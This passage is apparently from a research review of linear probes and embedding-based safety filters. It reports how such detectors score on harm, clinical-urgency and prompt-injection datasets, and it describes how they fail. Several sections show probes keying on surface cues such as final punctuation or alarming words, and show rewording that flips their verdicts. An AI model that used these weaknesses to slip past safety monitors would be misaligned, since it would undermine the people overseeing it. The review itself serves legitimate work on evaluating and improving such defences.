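To see what these rankings mean for decisions, Kadadekar set a threshold on the validation data so that a readout would accept at most 5% of unsafe responses. He then counted how many safe test responses it accepted. A random rule would accept 5% of both. These are the results for all-MiniLM-L6-v2:

| Dataset | Safe accepted, safe mean | Safe accepted, difference of means | Unsafe accepted, difference of means |
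|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 8.2% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.1% | 17.0% | 5.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1.9% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference of means accepted about 296 of 1,743 safe responses (17%) and about 91 unsafe ones. Relaxing the target from 5% to 10% raised the share of safe responses accepted to 25.0%. Better encoders helped only somewhat. At the 5% target, the larger chat model accepted 26.3% of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF and all-mpnet-base-v2 accepted 29.1% on Aegis, but no encoder exceeded 9.5% on BeaverTails.

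The study gives no such results for logistic regression. If the MiniLM probe's scores in both classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, its AUROC of 0.733 on PKU-SafeRLHF would mean accepting only about 22% of safe responses at the 5% target, though that would still be an improvement. Kadadekar recommends the difference of means only as a diagnostic baseline.

### Finding the direction with few labels or none

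Collecting thousands of unsafe examples may be impractical, so Kadadekar also tested cheaper ways to find the direction. In theory, a random mixture of safe and unsafe responses is enough, even without labels. If a share $\pi_u$ of the mixture is unsafe, its mean is

$$\mu_m = (1-\pi_u)\,\mu_s + \pi_u\,\mu_u$$

Subtracting it from the safe mean gives

$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi_u\,(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

This points in the same direction as the difference of means, but it is half as long with 50% unsafe responses and one-twentieth as long with 5%. Length doesn't affect the ranking, so the method would work perfectly if the two samples had exactly the same safe mean.

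In practice, the mean embedding of safe responses differs between the labelled sample and the unlabelled mixture. Kadadekar took the labelled safe responses from the training sample and the mixture from the validation data, which had different prompts. For the two human-labelled datasets, the validation data also included questions that didn't have both a safe and an unsafe answer. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe means of the two samples were 1.385 times as far apart as the safe and unsafe means in training. As unsafe responses become rarer, the useful signal shrinks but the error from this difference doesn't.

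The table shows the AUROC for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The methods all use the labelled safe responses and differ only in what information they use about the unsafe ones.

| Information about unsafe responses | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.358 |
| Unlabelled mixture, 5% unsafe | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.557 |
| Unlabelled mixture, original share | 0.581 | 0.623 | 0.701 |
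| Small labelled set | 0.571 | 0.625 | 0.753 |
| All unsafe training responses, labelled | 0.588 | 0.668 | 0.772 |

The original shares of unsafe responses were 57%, 50% and 29%. At these levels, the unlabelled mixture recovered most of what the full set of labels provided. At 5%, it recovered almost nothing on the human-labelled datasets. The unsafe share would be that low or lower for a chatbot whose traffic is mostly harmless, so averaging its traffic is unlikely to give a usable direction.

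The small labelled sets contained 105 unsafe responses for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis, all to prompts that appear in neither the training nor the test data. With these sets, AUROC across the four encoders was 0.571–0.612 on BeaverTails, 0.625–0.693 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.720–0.791 on Aegis. Someone who already has many safe examples may therefore need to label only a hundred or so unsafe ones to get most of the benefit of the difference of means. That benefit is modest on BeaverTails, where even the full set of labels gave an AUROC of at most 0.622.

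### Using the direction on another dataset

A direction that reflects harmfulness should also work on other datasets. Kadadekar fitted each readout on one dataset and tested it on the others. The difference of means was above chance in all 24 combinations of encoder, training set and test set, but its AUROC ranged from 0.532 to 0.698. The AUROC for similarity to the safe mean ranged from 0.253 to 0.544.

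The direction transferred well between BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a direction learned on BeaverTails scored 0.648 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.668 for one learned on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. On BeaverTails, the direction learned on PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than the one learned on BeaverTails (0.608 against 0.588), possibly because PKU-SafeRLHF has about twice as many training responses. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a Peking University team created both datasets, with related guidelines and answers from the Alpaca family of models.

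Transfer to and from Aegis was worse. On Aegis, the same encoder scored 0.628 with the BeaverTails direction and 0.585 with the PKU-SafeRLHF direction, well below the 0.772 it scored with Aegis's own direction. Directions learned on Aegis scored only 0.532 and 0.544 on the other two datasets. Aegis differs from them in its questions, response models and labellers, and the results don't show which difference matters most.

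The study covers only English responses, two sentence encoders from one family and two chat models from another. It uses only the last layer of the chat models and does not test a small nonlinear probe. The logistic regression's settings were not tuned, so a better supervised probe may exist. Kadadekar does not report separate results for kinds of harm such as violence or fraud, and did not test responses written to evade a detector.

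The results do not rule out every method trained only on safe examples. Some methods model how safe embeddings spread in each direction and flag responses outside the usual range. They may catch unusual responses that cosine similarity with the mean would miss, although they too depend on unsafe responses looking unusual. The study also does not cover encoders trained specifically for safety or guard models that read the whole text.

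## Harmful requests, clinical risk and other labels that need judgement

A chatbot's safety filter often has to classify a request before the chatbot has responded. One common design stores the embeddings of known unsafe requests and blocks any new request whose cosine similarity to one of them is too high. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested whether eleven sentence encoders could support such a filter in *Safe-Embed*. They measured only distances and trained no probe.

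### Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones

Kim and colleagues' first test used 250 pairs of requests, one safe and one unsafe, such as how to gut a fish and how to gut a human. Most came from XSTest, a dataset of harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse because they look dangerous. They expected an encoder suited to safety filtering to place the two requests in a pair far apart.

Two random prompts have an average cosine of 0.721 in Sentence-T5 Base but only 0.092 in SBERT-all, an encoder from the Sentence-BERT family. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each cosine using the encoder's average $m$ for random prompts:

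$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - m}{1 - m}$$

A raw cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.28 for Sentence-T5 Base and 0.78 for SBERT-all. These are the averages over all eleven encoders for seven of the ten kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | What makes one request safe | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|
| History | It asks for a fact, not a justification | 0.637 |
| Context | The act takes place in a safe setting, such as a video game | 0.592 |
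| Discrimination, group changed | The target is nonsensical | 0.531 |
| Target | The act is aimed at something harmless | 0.486 |
| Homonyms | A word has a different, harmless meaning | 0.419 |
| Discrimination, action changed | The action is nonsensical | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | A violent word is a figure of speech | 0.359 |

The encoders had the most trouble with history and context. Most of them produced similar embeddings for questions about why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to do so, and for a question about how to steal a car with and without the words "in GTA 4".

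The two discrimination rows show that this distance does not track harm. One unsafe request asks for reasons why gay people should not get married. Replacing "gay people" with animals or "get married" with "time travel" makes it harmless, but changing the action moves the embedding further on average. Homonyms and figurative language probably score well for a similar reason, since killing a computer process and killing a person are different topics. The study also has no control pairs in which an equally large edit leaves the safety label unchanged, so an encoder whose embeddings moved far after every edit would score well.

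### Harm categories that form clusters

Kim and colleagues also asked whether unsafe requests of the same kind lie close together. They took 939 unsafe requests from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, which sorts them into 12 types of harm, and defined *categorical purity*. For a category $C$, it is the average share of a request's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same category:

$$\mathrm{CP}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} \frac{\text{neighbours of } p \text{ that are in } C}{10}$$

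Purity was highest for leaks of personal information and for stereotypes. Requests for a colleague's email address or phone number resemble each other in subject and form. Purity was lowest for disinformation and second lowest for hate speech. The disinformation category includes rumours about 5G, fake news about a competitor and spam comments. Members of a category lie close together in embedding space if they share a topic, and disinformation can be about any topic.

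Purity also depends on category size. Random embeddings would give each category a purity roughly equal to its share of the dataset, so larger categories would score higher. Because every request in this test is unsafe, high purity shows that an encoder can group harms by type, but not that it can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The largest Sentence-T5 model had the best average purity. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the strongest general encoders in the study, scored below the smallest Sentence-T5. Readouts trained on the same OpenAI encoder in two later studies had very different results.

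### Urgency in questions from cancer patients

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) worked with oncologists on a filter for a hospital chatbot. The filter was meant to grade each patient's query on three scales, because a question about parking and a report of breathing trouble need different handling.

| Scale | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | A cough | Diarrhoea six times a day after chemotherapy | A swollen face and trouble breathing |
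| Psychological urgency | A question about side effects | Crying every day since the diagnosis | Suicidal intent |
| Topic sensitivity | Where to go for screening | What "HER2-positive" means | How to tell one's children about the diagnosis |

The data came from 79,658 Czech searches on a cancer centre's website, sorted into topic clusters. No cluster appeared in both training and evaluation.

The readout is again a difference-of-means direction, computed from pairs of one grade-2 query and one grade-0 query, ideally on the same topic. If both queries concern the side effects of chemotherapy, subtracting their embeddings removes much of the information about chemotherapy. Two thresholds turn a query's score along this direction into a grade.

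Real emergencies are rare in search logs. Řeháček and colleagues found only 28 queries with the highest medical urgency and 2 with suicidal intent, and kept all of them for evaluation. To create training examples, they had a language model rewrite real queries to make them more urgent while keeping their topic, length and register. A second model, which was not given the intended grade, checked the results.

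Two oncologists graded 200 queries, and the main test used the 90 real ones. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It counts a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. The first column shows agreement between the oncologists, and the last three show results for language models that were given the query and the grading rules.

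| Scale | Oncologists | Probe | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

On both urgency scales, the probe differed from the two open models by no more than the margin of error. That margin is wide because there were so few queries, and the test could establish equivalence only to within 0.18.

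### What an instruction changes

The probe's scores depended heavily on whether the encoder received an instruction. Three of the four encoders accept an instruction describing the task along with the query. Their weights stay frozen, but the instruction is part of the input, so it changes the query's embedding.

| Encoder | Medical, no instruction | Medical, specific instruction | Psychological, no instruction | Psychological, generic instruction |
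|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Harrier-27B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.25 | n/a | 0.51 | n/a |

Even Harrier, with 27 billion parameters, reached only 0.30 on medical urgency without an instruction. An instruction that described the scale roughly doubled or tripled the score for all three encoders. This benefit from instructions is the clearest advantage of newer encoders in these studies, but it is not reliable, because a generic instruction reduced Harrier's score for psychological urgency to almost zero.

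Řeháček and colleagues picked the best encoder and instruction for each scale using the same 90 queries they report results on. This matters little for medical urgency, where six combinations scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but more for psychological urgency, where the best combination scored 0.81 and the next best 0.67. The logs contained only two real queries with suicidal intent, so the 0.81 mostly reflects how well the probe separates distress from no distress.

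### Controls, and the scale that failed

Two controls suggest that the urgency directions reflect more than topic or the style of the rewritten queries. Shuffling the training grades reduced performance to chance. In pairs on the same topic, changing the medical urgency grade moved the score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and changing the psychological urgency grade moved it 6.2 times as far. These grade changes moved the score in the right direction in at least 94% of cases.

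For topic sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9, and 78% of the changes went in the right direction. A query's topic cluster explained 81% of the variance in its topic sensitivity score, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency.

The scale defined by subject matter did worst, even though sentence encoders are good at representing topic. A sensitive query and a neutral one cannot share a topic if the topic is what makes the first one sensitive. None of the grade-2 queries on this scale had a matched partner, so the procedure compared 82% of them with the average of all grade-0 queries, most of which were administrative. The resulting direction ran from administrative to medical questions, so it separated a question about opening hours from one about treatment, but not a question about treatment from one about dying.

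The two oncologists also disagreed at first on how to label 101 of the 200 queries, nearly always over whether an acute physical emergency makes a topic sensitive, before agreeing on a rule that it does not. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about this label and this way of finding a direction than about what the embeddings contain. A linear classifier trained on all three grades did better, with a kappa of 0.58, although this contradicts the paper's list of controls, according to which such a classifier brought no improvement.

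In use, the medical probe gave none of the 28 emergencies a grade of 0, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed eight. But the probe escalated about 26 of 133 harmless queries, while the language model escalated none. GPT-5.4 labelled the emergencies, not a clinician, and zero misses in 28 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 10%.

### Symptoms or just mental health

*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) examined a question raised by the topic sensitivity result: whether embeddings reflect clinical distinctions within a broad topic. It used posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about subjects such as fitness or personal finance. The study assigned each community an expert-informed list of symptoms, averaged the embeddings of its posts, and checked whether communities with similar symptoms also had similar average embeddings.

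Over all 28 communities, the rank correlation with the expert distances was 0.703 for the frozen Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 0.735 for the 4B version. A matrix that records only whether two communities are on the same side of the split between mental health and everything else correlates with the expert distances at 0.71, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

The better test uses only the 17 mental-health communities, which removes this divide. The correlation there was 0.541 for the smaller encoder and 0.628 for the larger one, so the frozen embeddings do reflect some finer structure. Controlling for the posts' emotional tone barely changed the results. Controlling for their topics lowered the correlation to 0.42 and 0.45, but the starting values indicate that this analysis used all 28 communities. It therefore doesn't show how much symptom structure would remain within the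 mental-health communities after controlling for topic.

Averaging over many posts also removes most of what is specific to each one. Zhu and colleagues show that r/depression and r/suicidewatch can be close for clinically sensible reasons, a much weaker claim than that a symptom can be detected in a single post.

### Attacks, toxic posts and risky replies

Other researchers have trained ordinary classifiers on frozen embeddings for tasks closer to everyday moderation. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) studied jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model processes. They trained on 694 prompts from three public datasets, 504 of them adversarial, and tested on another 149. They then ran a second test on new sources, using 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.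 The table gives averages over three random splits of the training data.

| Detector | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, new sources | Caught at 5% false alarms, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) with logistic regression | 0.896 | 0.673 | 28% |
| Frozen BGE-small with logistic regression | 0.933 | 0.828 | 41% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.986 | 0.854 | 52% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.868 | 58% |

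On familiar sources, the embedding probe was only slightly better than counting words and pairs of words. Its advantage was much larger on new sources, where the probe came close to the fine-tuned models in AUROC but caught fewer attacks than they did at a low false-alarm rate. The harmful requests and ordinary instructions were not matched by topic, so the 0.828 is not evidence that the probe could handle pairs like those in XSTest.

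A third test paired injection attacks with harmless prompts full of suspicious words such as "ignore" and "system". The word counts gave the best overall result, with a macro-F1 (the average F1 of the two classes) of about 0.81, ahead of both the embedding probe and the fine-tuned models. Surface features also detected injection attacks well in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), where a linear classifier using only short strings of characters reached an F1 of 0.921 on 524 held-out prompts.

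*LionGuard 2* (2025) trained a network with 0.85 million parameters on frozen embeddings to detect toxic posts. In a pilot on 31,000 sentences of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, it matched a fine-tuned Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters. For some harms, the network estimates the probability of two levels of severity, such as discriminatory remarks and outright hate speech. Its design prevents it from rating the more severe level as more probable than the milder one.

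In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot responses instead of requests. They argue that psychological harm depends too much on the user to be visible in a single message, so they looked for eight behaviours that may contribute to it. These include claiming to be conscious, claiming to have a body, and encouraging users to replace friends with the chatbot. They trained on 47,062 synthetic responses labelled by language models. For the final results, they tested on a held-out 30% of 644 responses labelled by one person, and they kept related test cases together when splitting the data.

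Logistic regression on text-embedding-3-large reached an average F1 of 0.744 across the eight behaviours, compared with 0.771 for a language model that judged each response directly. In *Safe-Embed*, distances between text-embedding-3-large embeddings clustered harm types poorly, and the encoder's single direction for medical urgency scored 0.25. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but thousands of labels for a narrowly defined behaviour evidently let a probe extract more information from the embeddings than distances or a single direction did.

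### Whether a small network beats a linear probe

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for harmful prompts that also classifies embeddings, offers logistic regression for speed and tree ensembles for better detection. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether a more flexible classifier helps by comparing their eight logistic regressions, which have about 25,000 weights in total, with a network of two hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. They trained the network five times and averaged the predictions. Mean average precision, which is higher when true examples rank near the top, was 0.811 for the network and 0.816 for logistic regression. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.054, so either could have a modest advantage.

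Řeháček and colleagues also found no gain from using a small network on topic sensitivity, the scale where a single direction had failed. But Ciani and colleagues' small network predicted the emotional ratings of words somewhat better than linear regression did.

One possible reason is the small number of positive examples. Only 2.7% of Akpinar and colleagues' labels were positive, or about 1,260 per behaviour. A linear probe with 3,072 coordinates is already flexible enough to fit that many examples, and a network can overfit them more easily. None of these studies tested how the comparison changes with more data.

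### Wording, degree, speaker and context

*Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings* (Zhang, Burian and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence on which changes of meaning alter an embedding consistently. It covers 13 kinds of edit, using 126 Czech sentences and nearly 7,000 rewritten versions of them. In one example, the original sentence is that four members of a family died, and the variants put this in the future, make it probable, turn it into a prohibition, or reverse it (four members were born). The researchers subtracted the original's embedding from each variant's and trained classifiers to identify the kind of edit from the difference.

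With both SBERT and LaBSE, a multilingual encoder trained on translations, the classifiers did well at recognising sentences edited to express past, future, possibility or prohibition. Word counts did about equally well, because each of these edits tends to add typical words. F1 stayed below 0.5 for opposite meanings and below 0.4 for nonsense made by shuffling words, although people find both easy to spot. No single word marks an opposite, since "lost their lives" becomes "were born" in one sentence and other sentences need different changes. Many harm labels also lack typical words. A request that justifies an atrocity can differ from a history question by a single common word, although explicit statements of suicidal intent use a fairly small vocabulary.

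A consistent direction is harder to find when examples differ in degree. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the embedding differences for each kind of edit and used the average to predict new embeddings. This worked worst for generalisation, where the predictions were further from the true embeddings than predictions made with shuffled labels. They suggest that writers generalised to varying extents, from "four people died" to something much vaguer. A severity scale with clearly defined grades, like the two urgency scales, avoids some of this variation.

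It can also matter whose feelings or actions a text describes. Akpinar and colleagues' detectors did worst on responses in which the chatbot claims emotions, with an F1 of 0.526 to 0.576. "I miss you" counts as such a claim, but the pleasantry "I'm happy to help" and remarks about the user's sadness do not, although all three contain emotional language. The language model that read the full text did just as badly, so the embedding cannot be the only cause. On real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, where role-play is common, only an estimated 38% of the linear probe's flags were correct across six of the behaviours.

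The phrase "in GTA 4" is at least part of the text the encoder receives, even if it moves the embedding very little. A patient's treatment history, like the sender's authorisation in the malware example, is often missing from the text. A patient may enter only "diarrhoea", a symptom that can be a dangerous complication of immunotherapy. In *CG-Probes*, oncologists graded only what a query states, so "diarrhoea" alone gets a medical urgency of 0. A probe can learn labels assigned this way, but some patients whose queries get a 0 may need urgent care.

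## Word cues and matched tests: what a high probe score shows

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may be a surface cue that correlates with the label. For example, a probe might be trained to predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, a sentence contains. "Anna, a doctor, moved to Rome" has two: that Anna is a doctor, and that she moved to Rome. Longer sentences usually contain more propositions, so the probe could do well just by estimating length.

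*Verifiable but Not Predictable* tested this on frozen embeddings of Wikipedia sentences in which three people had each marked the propositions. It fitted linear probes on 5,062 sentences and tested them on 539 others. The last column covers 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, where guessing is right half the time.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with human count | After removing length | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
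|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | about 0 | cannot order them |
| Count of verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.06 | 48.3% |
| Probe, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.827 | 0.49 | 69.8% |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.768 | 0.40 | 66.9% |
| Probe, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.789 | 0.46 | 71.0% |

In the first column, counting tokens scores 0.810 and beats two of the three probes, including the one on the largest encoder, which scores 0.789. That 0.789 alone doesn't show that the encoder represents propositions well, because counting tokens scores higher without any understanding of the text.

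To control for length, the study subtracts whatever token count can predict from both the predictions and the human counts, then correlates what is left. The probes still have correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, so the embeddings hold information about propositions beyond length. Results on long sentences also support this. Among sentences with at least 36 tokens, the correlation for token count drops to 0.456, while the MiniLM probe still reaches 0.724.

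The probe might use cues other than length, such as commas or the word "and". It is probably not just counting verbs, since counting verbs and event nouns does no better than chance on equal-length pairs. Cues are harder to control for with harm labels, because many words, topics and sentence forms go with those labels and a researcher may not think of them all. Most studies that have tried to control for them use hidden states from language models instead of sentence embeddings.

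### How a probe can end up counting words

Suppose a text's vector $h$ is the average of fixed vectors, one for each word. If $f_v$ is the share of the text's words that are $v$, and $e_v$ is that word's vector, a linear probe computes

$$w \cdot h + b = \sum_v f_v\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

A linear probe on the sum of fixed word vectors is a bag-of-words classifier. Each word $v$ has a weight, $w \cdot e_v$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $e_v$ is the word's vector. The score adds up the weights of the words that occur, regardless of order. In an encoder or language model, each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, so a probe can use more than word counts. But if the words already separate the classes, training puts little pressure on the probe to use anything else.

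Surface cues can separate harmful from harmless prompts in common harm datasets. Many studies take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while Alpaca prompts typically don't. A rule based only on the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probes.

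Words alone also separate these datasets well. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The probes were nearly always more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers mostly scored above 95%, ranging from 84% to 100%.

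A similar score means that the 98% is no evidence of anything more than word counting. It doesn't prove that the probe counts words, because two classifiers can reach the same answer from different information.

### Probes on a nearly untrained model

A network with random weights cannot have learned what harm is, so any success of a probe on it must come from the text itself. Maruyama and Pace tested 39 versions of the language model OLMo 3 7B, saved at different points in its training. For each version, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 hidden states of harmful BeaverTails prompts and Alpaca prompts. AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, although they had expected it to rise as the model learned.

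This is possible under the formula above because random vectors still differ from word to word, so a readout can give "kill" and "healthy" different weights.

When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC for the earliest training checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during training and was high by the end. The probe therefore seems to use something in the trained model that random weights lack. The early scores were still above chance, perhaps because the rewritten prompts kept much of their sentence structure.

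This is an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, and the site's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper. However, Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Probes on the first layer of their models, where little processing has happened, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets.

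### What random labels can and cannot catch

Shuffling the labels is a common control, but it does not show whether a probe relies on word cues. If a probe has learned to associate "bomb" with harmfulness, shuffling breaks the link between the word and the label, so AUROC falls to 0.5 and the probe passes the control.

Shuffled labels help find mistakes that leak the answer into the prediction. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* describes such a mistake in its pilot study, which it retracted. The pilot had only 48 sentences. It tested each one with a probe trained on the other 47, but first rescaled the embeddings using all 48. The results looked plausible. After removing the effect of length, the correlation was 0.14 for the older encoder and 0.58 for a newer one. This gap disappeared in the full study.

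A simplified version shows how the leak can work. Subtracting the overall mean from all 48 vectors makes them add up to zero, so the held-out vector $z_{48}$ is minus the sum of the others. Suppose the labels $y_i$ are centred in the same way. With more dimensions than sentences, a linear probe can fit the 47 training labels exactly, and then

$$w \cdot z_{48} = -\sum_{i=1}^{47} w \cdot z_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{47} y_i = y_{48}$$

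The probe predicts the hidden label perfectly without having learned anything. Shuffled labels also add up to zero, so the probe would score perfectly on them too, which would have exposed the error.

Another kind of control replaces the real label with one based on an unrelated rule. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* built 38 such labels, including whether a prompt starts with "How" and whether it is longer than the median. Distillation turned the harm direction by 30 to 35 degrees and the directions for the control labels by similar amounts, so the rotation does not suggest that distillation changed how the models represent harm in particular.

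### Testing on someone else's dataset

A probe that has learned the quirks of one dataset should do worse on another. Two studies of hidden states tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe with Alpaca as the harmless class and one of two collections of harmful questions as the harmful class. They then tested the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests. With one collection, the Llama-3.1-8B probe was 99.5% accurate on data like its training data, but flagged only 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. With the other, it flagged 15.2% and 7.5%. One probe on a larger Gemma model flagged nothing in HarmBench.

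Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca, using twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. The mean AUROC was 0.982. With Alpaca as the harmless set, it was 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench, neither of which he used for training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes detected 79.7% of harmful prompts on average.

The papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues count how many harmful prompts score above a threshold fixed during training. If all scores are lower on a new dataset, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and so have a high AUROC, but miss every harmful prompt until someone lowers the threshold.

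Another likely reason is the form of the prompts. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist of instructions. A probe trained to separate Alpaca's instructions from harmful questions may have learned to recognise questions, and would then classify "Write a tutorial on making a bomb" as harmless. Llorente-Saguer's training data had instructions in both the harmful and harmless classes, so a probe could not rely on this cue. Neither paper tests this explanation.

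A probe that transfers well between harmful datasets may be detecting their shared vocabulary rather than harm. Llorente-Saguer compared his directions with random ones and with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, but not with word counts. Schwarz adapted the same method to five larger models and included that comparison. Classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca using only words or only short strings of characters separated new AdvBench prompts from the safe prompts in XSTest with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, respectively.

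Llorente-Saguer's probes separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's safe prompts slightly better (0.998) than from Alpaca prompts (0.992), even though XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words and so should be harder to tell from harmful ones. The form of the prompts may again be responsible, since many XSTest prompts are questions. XSTest's safe prompts are therefore a demanding test of a probe only if the harmful prompts resemble them.

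His results weaken a different objection, that such probes merely detect that the model is about to refuse. He also tested versions of the models whose weights had been edited to remove refusal behaviour, and their AUROC differed by at most 0.003 from that of the original chat models.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the form

Instead of looking for another dataset, a researcher can edit the harmful prompts so that they become harmless but keep their form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original pattern. These are the results for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with Alpaca as the harmless class:

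| Test prompts | Correct answer | AdvBench, correct | HarmBench, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Harmful content replaced | Harmless | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Replaced and reworded | Harmless | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The probe flagged about four in five harmless prompts that kept the original form, but almost none after rewording. In tests on a Gemma model, logistic regression and a small neural network made the same mistake, so a more flexible probe doesn't fix it.

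This is strong evidence about what these probes learned, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. The training data may not have included any harmless prompts in the form of AdvBench or HarmBench, in which case the probe had no examples showing that such prompts can be harmless. The last row is also hard to interpret because Maruyama and Pace used the same edited datasets and found that the reworded prompts raised AUROC even for barely trained versions of OLMo. Rewording only the harmless prompts gives them a distinct style, which a probe can also use to separate them from the harmful ones.

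Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to use this understanding. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. But they used the original prompts, which word counts can also separate into safe and harmful. The edited prompts would have been a better test.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) removed the most predictive words instead of replacing them. AUROC for probes on the hidden states of several models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended on those words. The paper interprets the drop as a collapse, but the remaining text still separated the two classes, since reversing the probes' scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The paper also proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which did better in a pilot.

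### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Most of Kim and colleagues' pairs come from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound harmful and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. This overlap makes it much harder for a word-count classifier to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

*Linear Probes Transfer* trained probes on XSTest using hidden states from four base models. It tested each probe on types of prompt absent from that probe's training data, so a probe trained on figures of speech might be tested on historical questions. It then applied the probes to OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic requests and 1,319 that sound harmful but are not. The last column gives the share of those 1,319 that the probe flagged at its default threshold.

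| Model or baseline | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, and did so on every group of held-out prompt types. This is some of the best evidence that hidden states contain more information about harm than the words alone. On OR-Bench, the lead shrank to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 0.20 for the largest model.

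The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but about a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 59% to 81% of toxic requests. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which come from OR-Bench's own moderation process rather than an independent review.

Thresholds transferred poorly between the two datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

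False alarms also depend heavily on the training data. On XSTest's safe prompts, Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%, while Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2%. A low rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on other harmless requests, as Schwarz's next test showed.

### Pairs on the same topic

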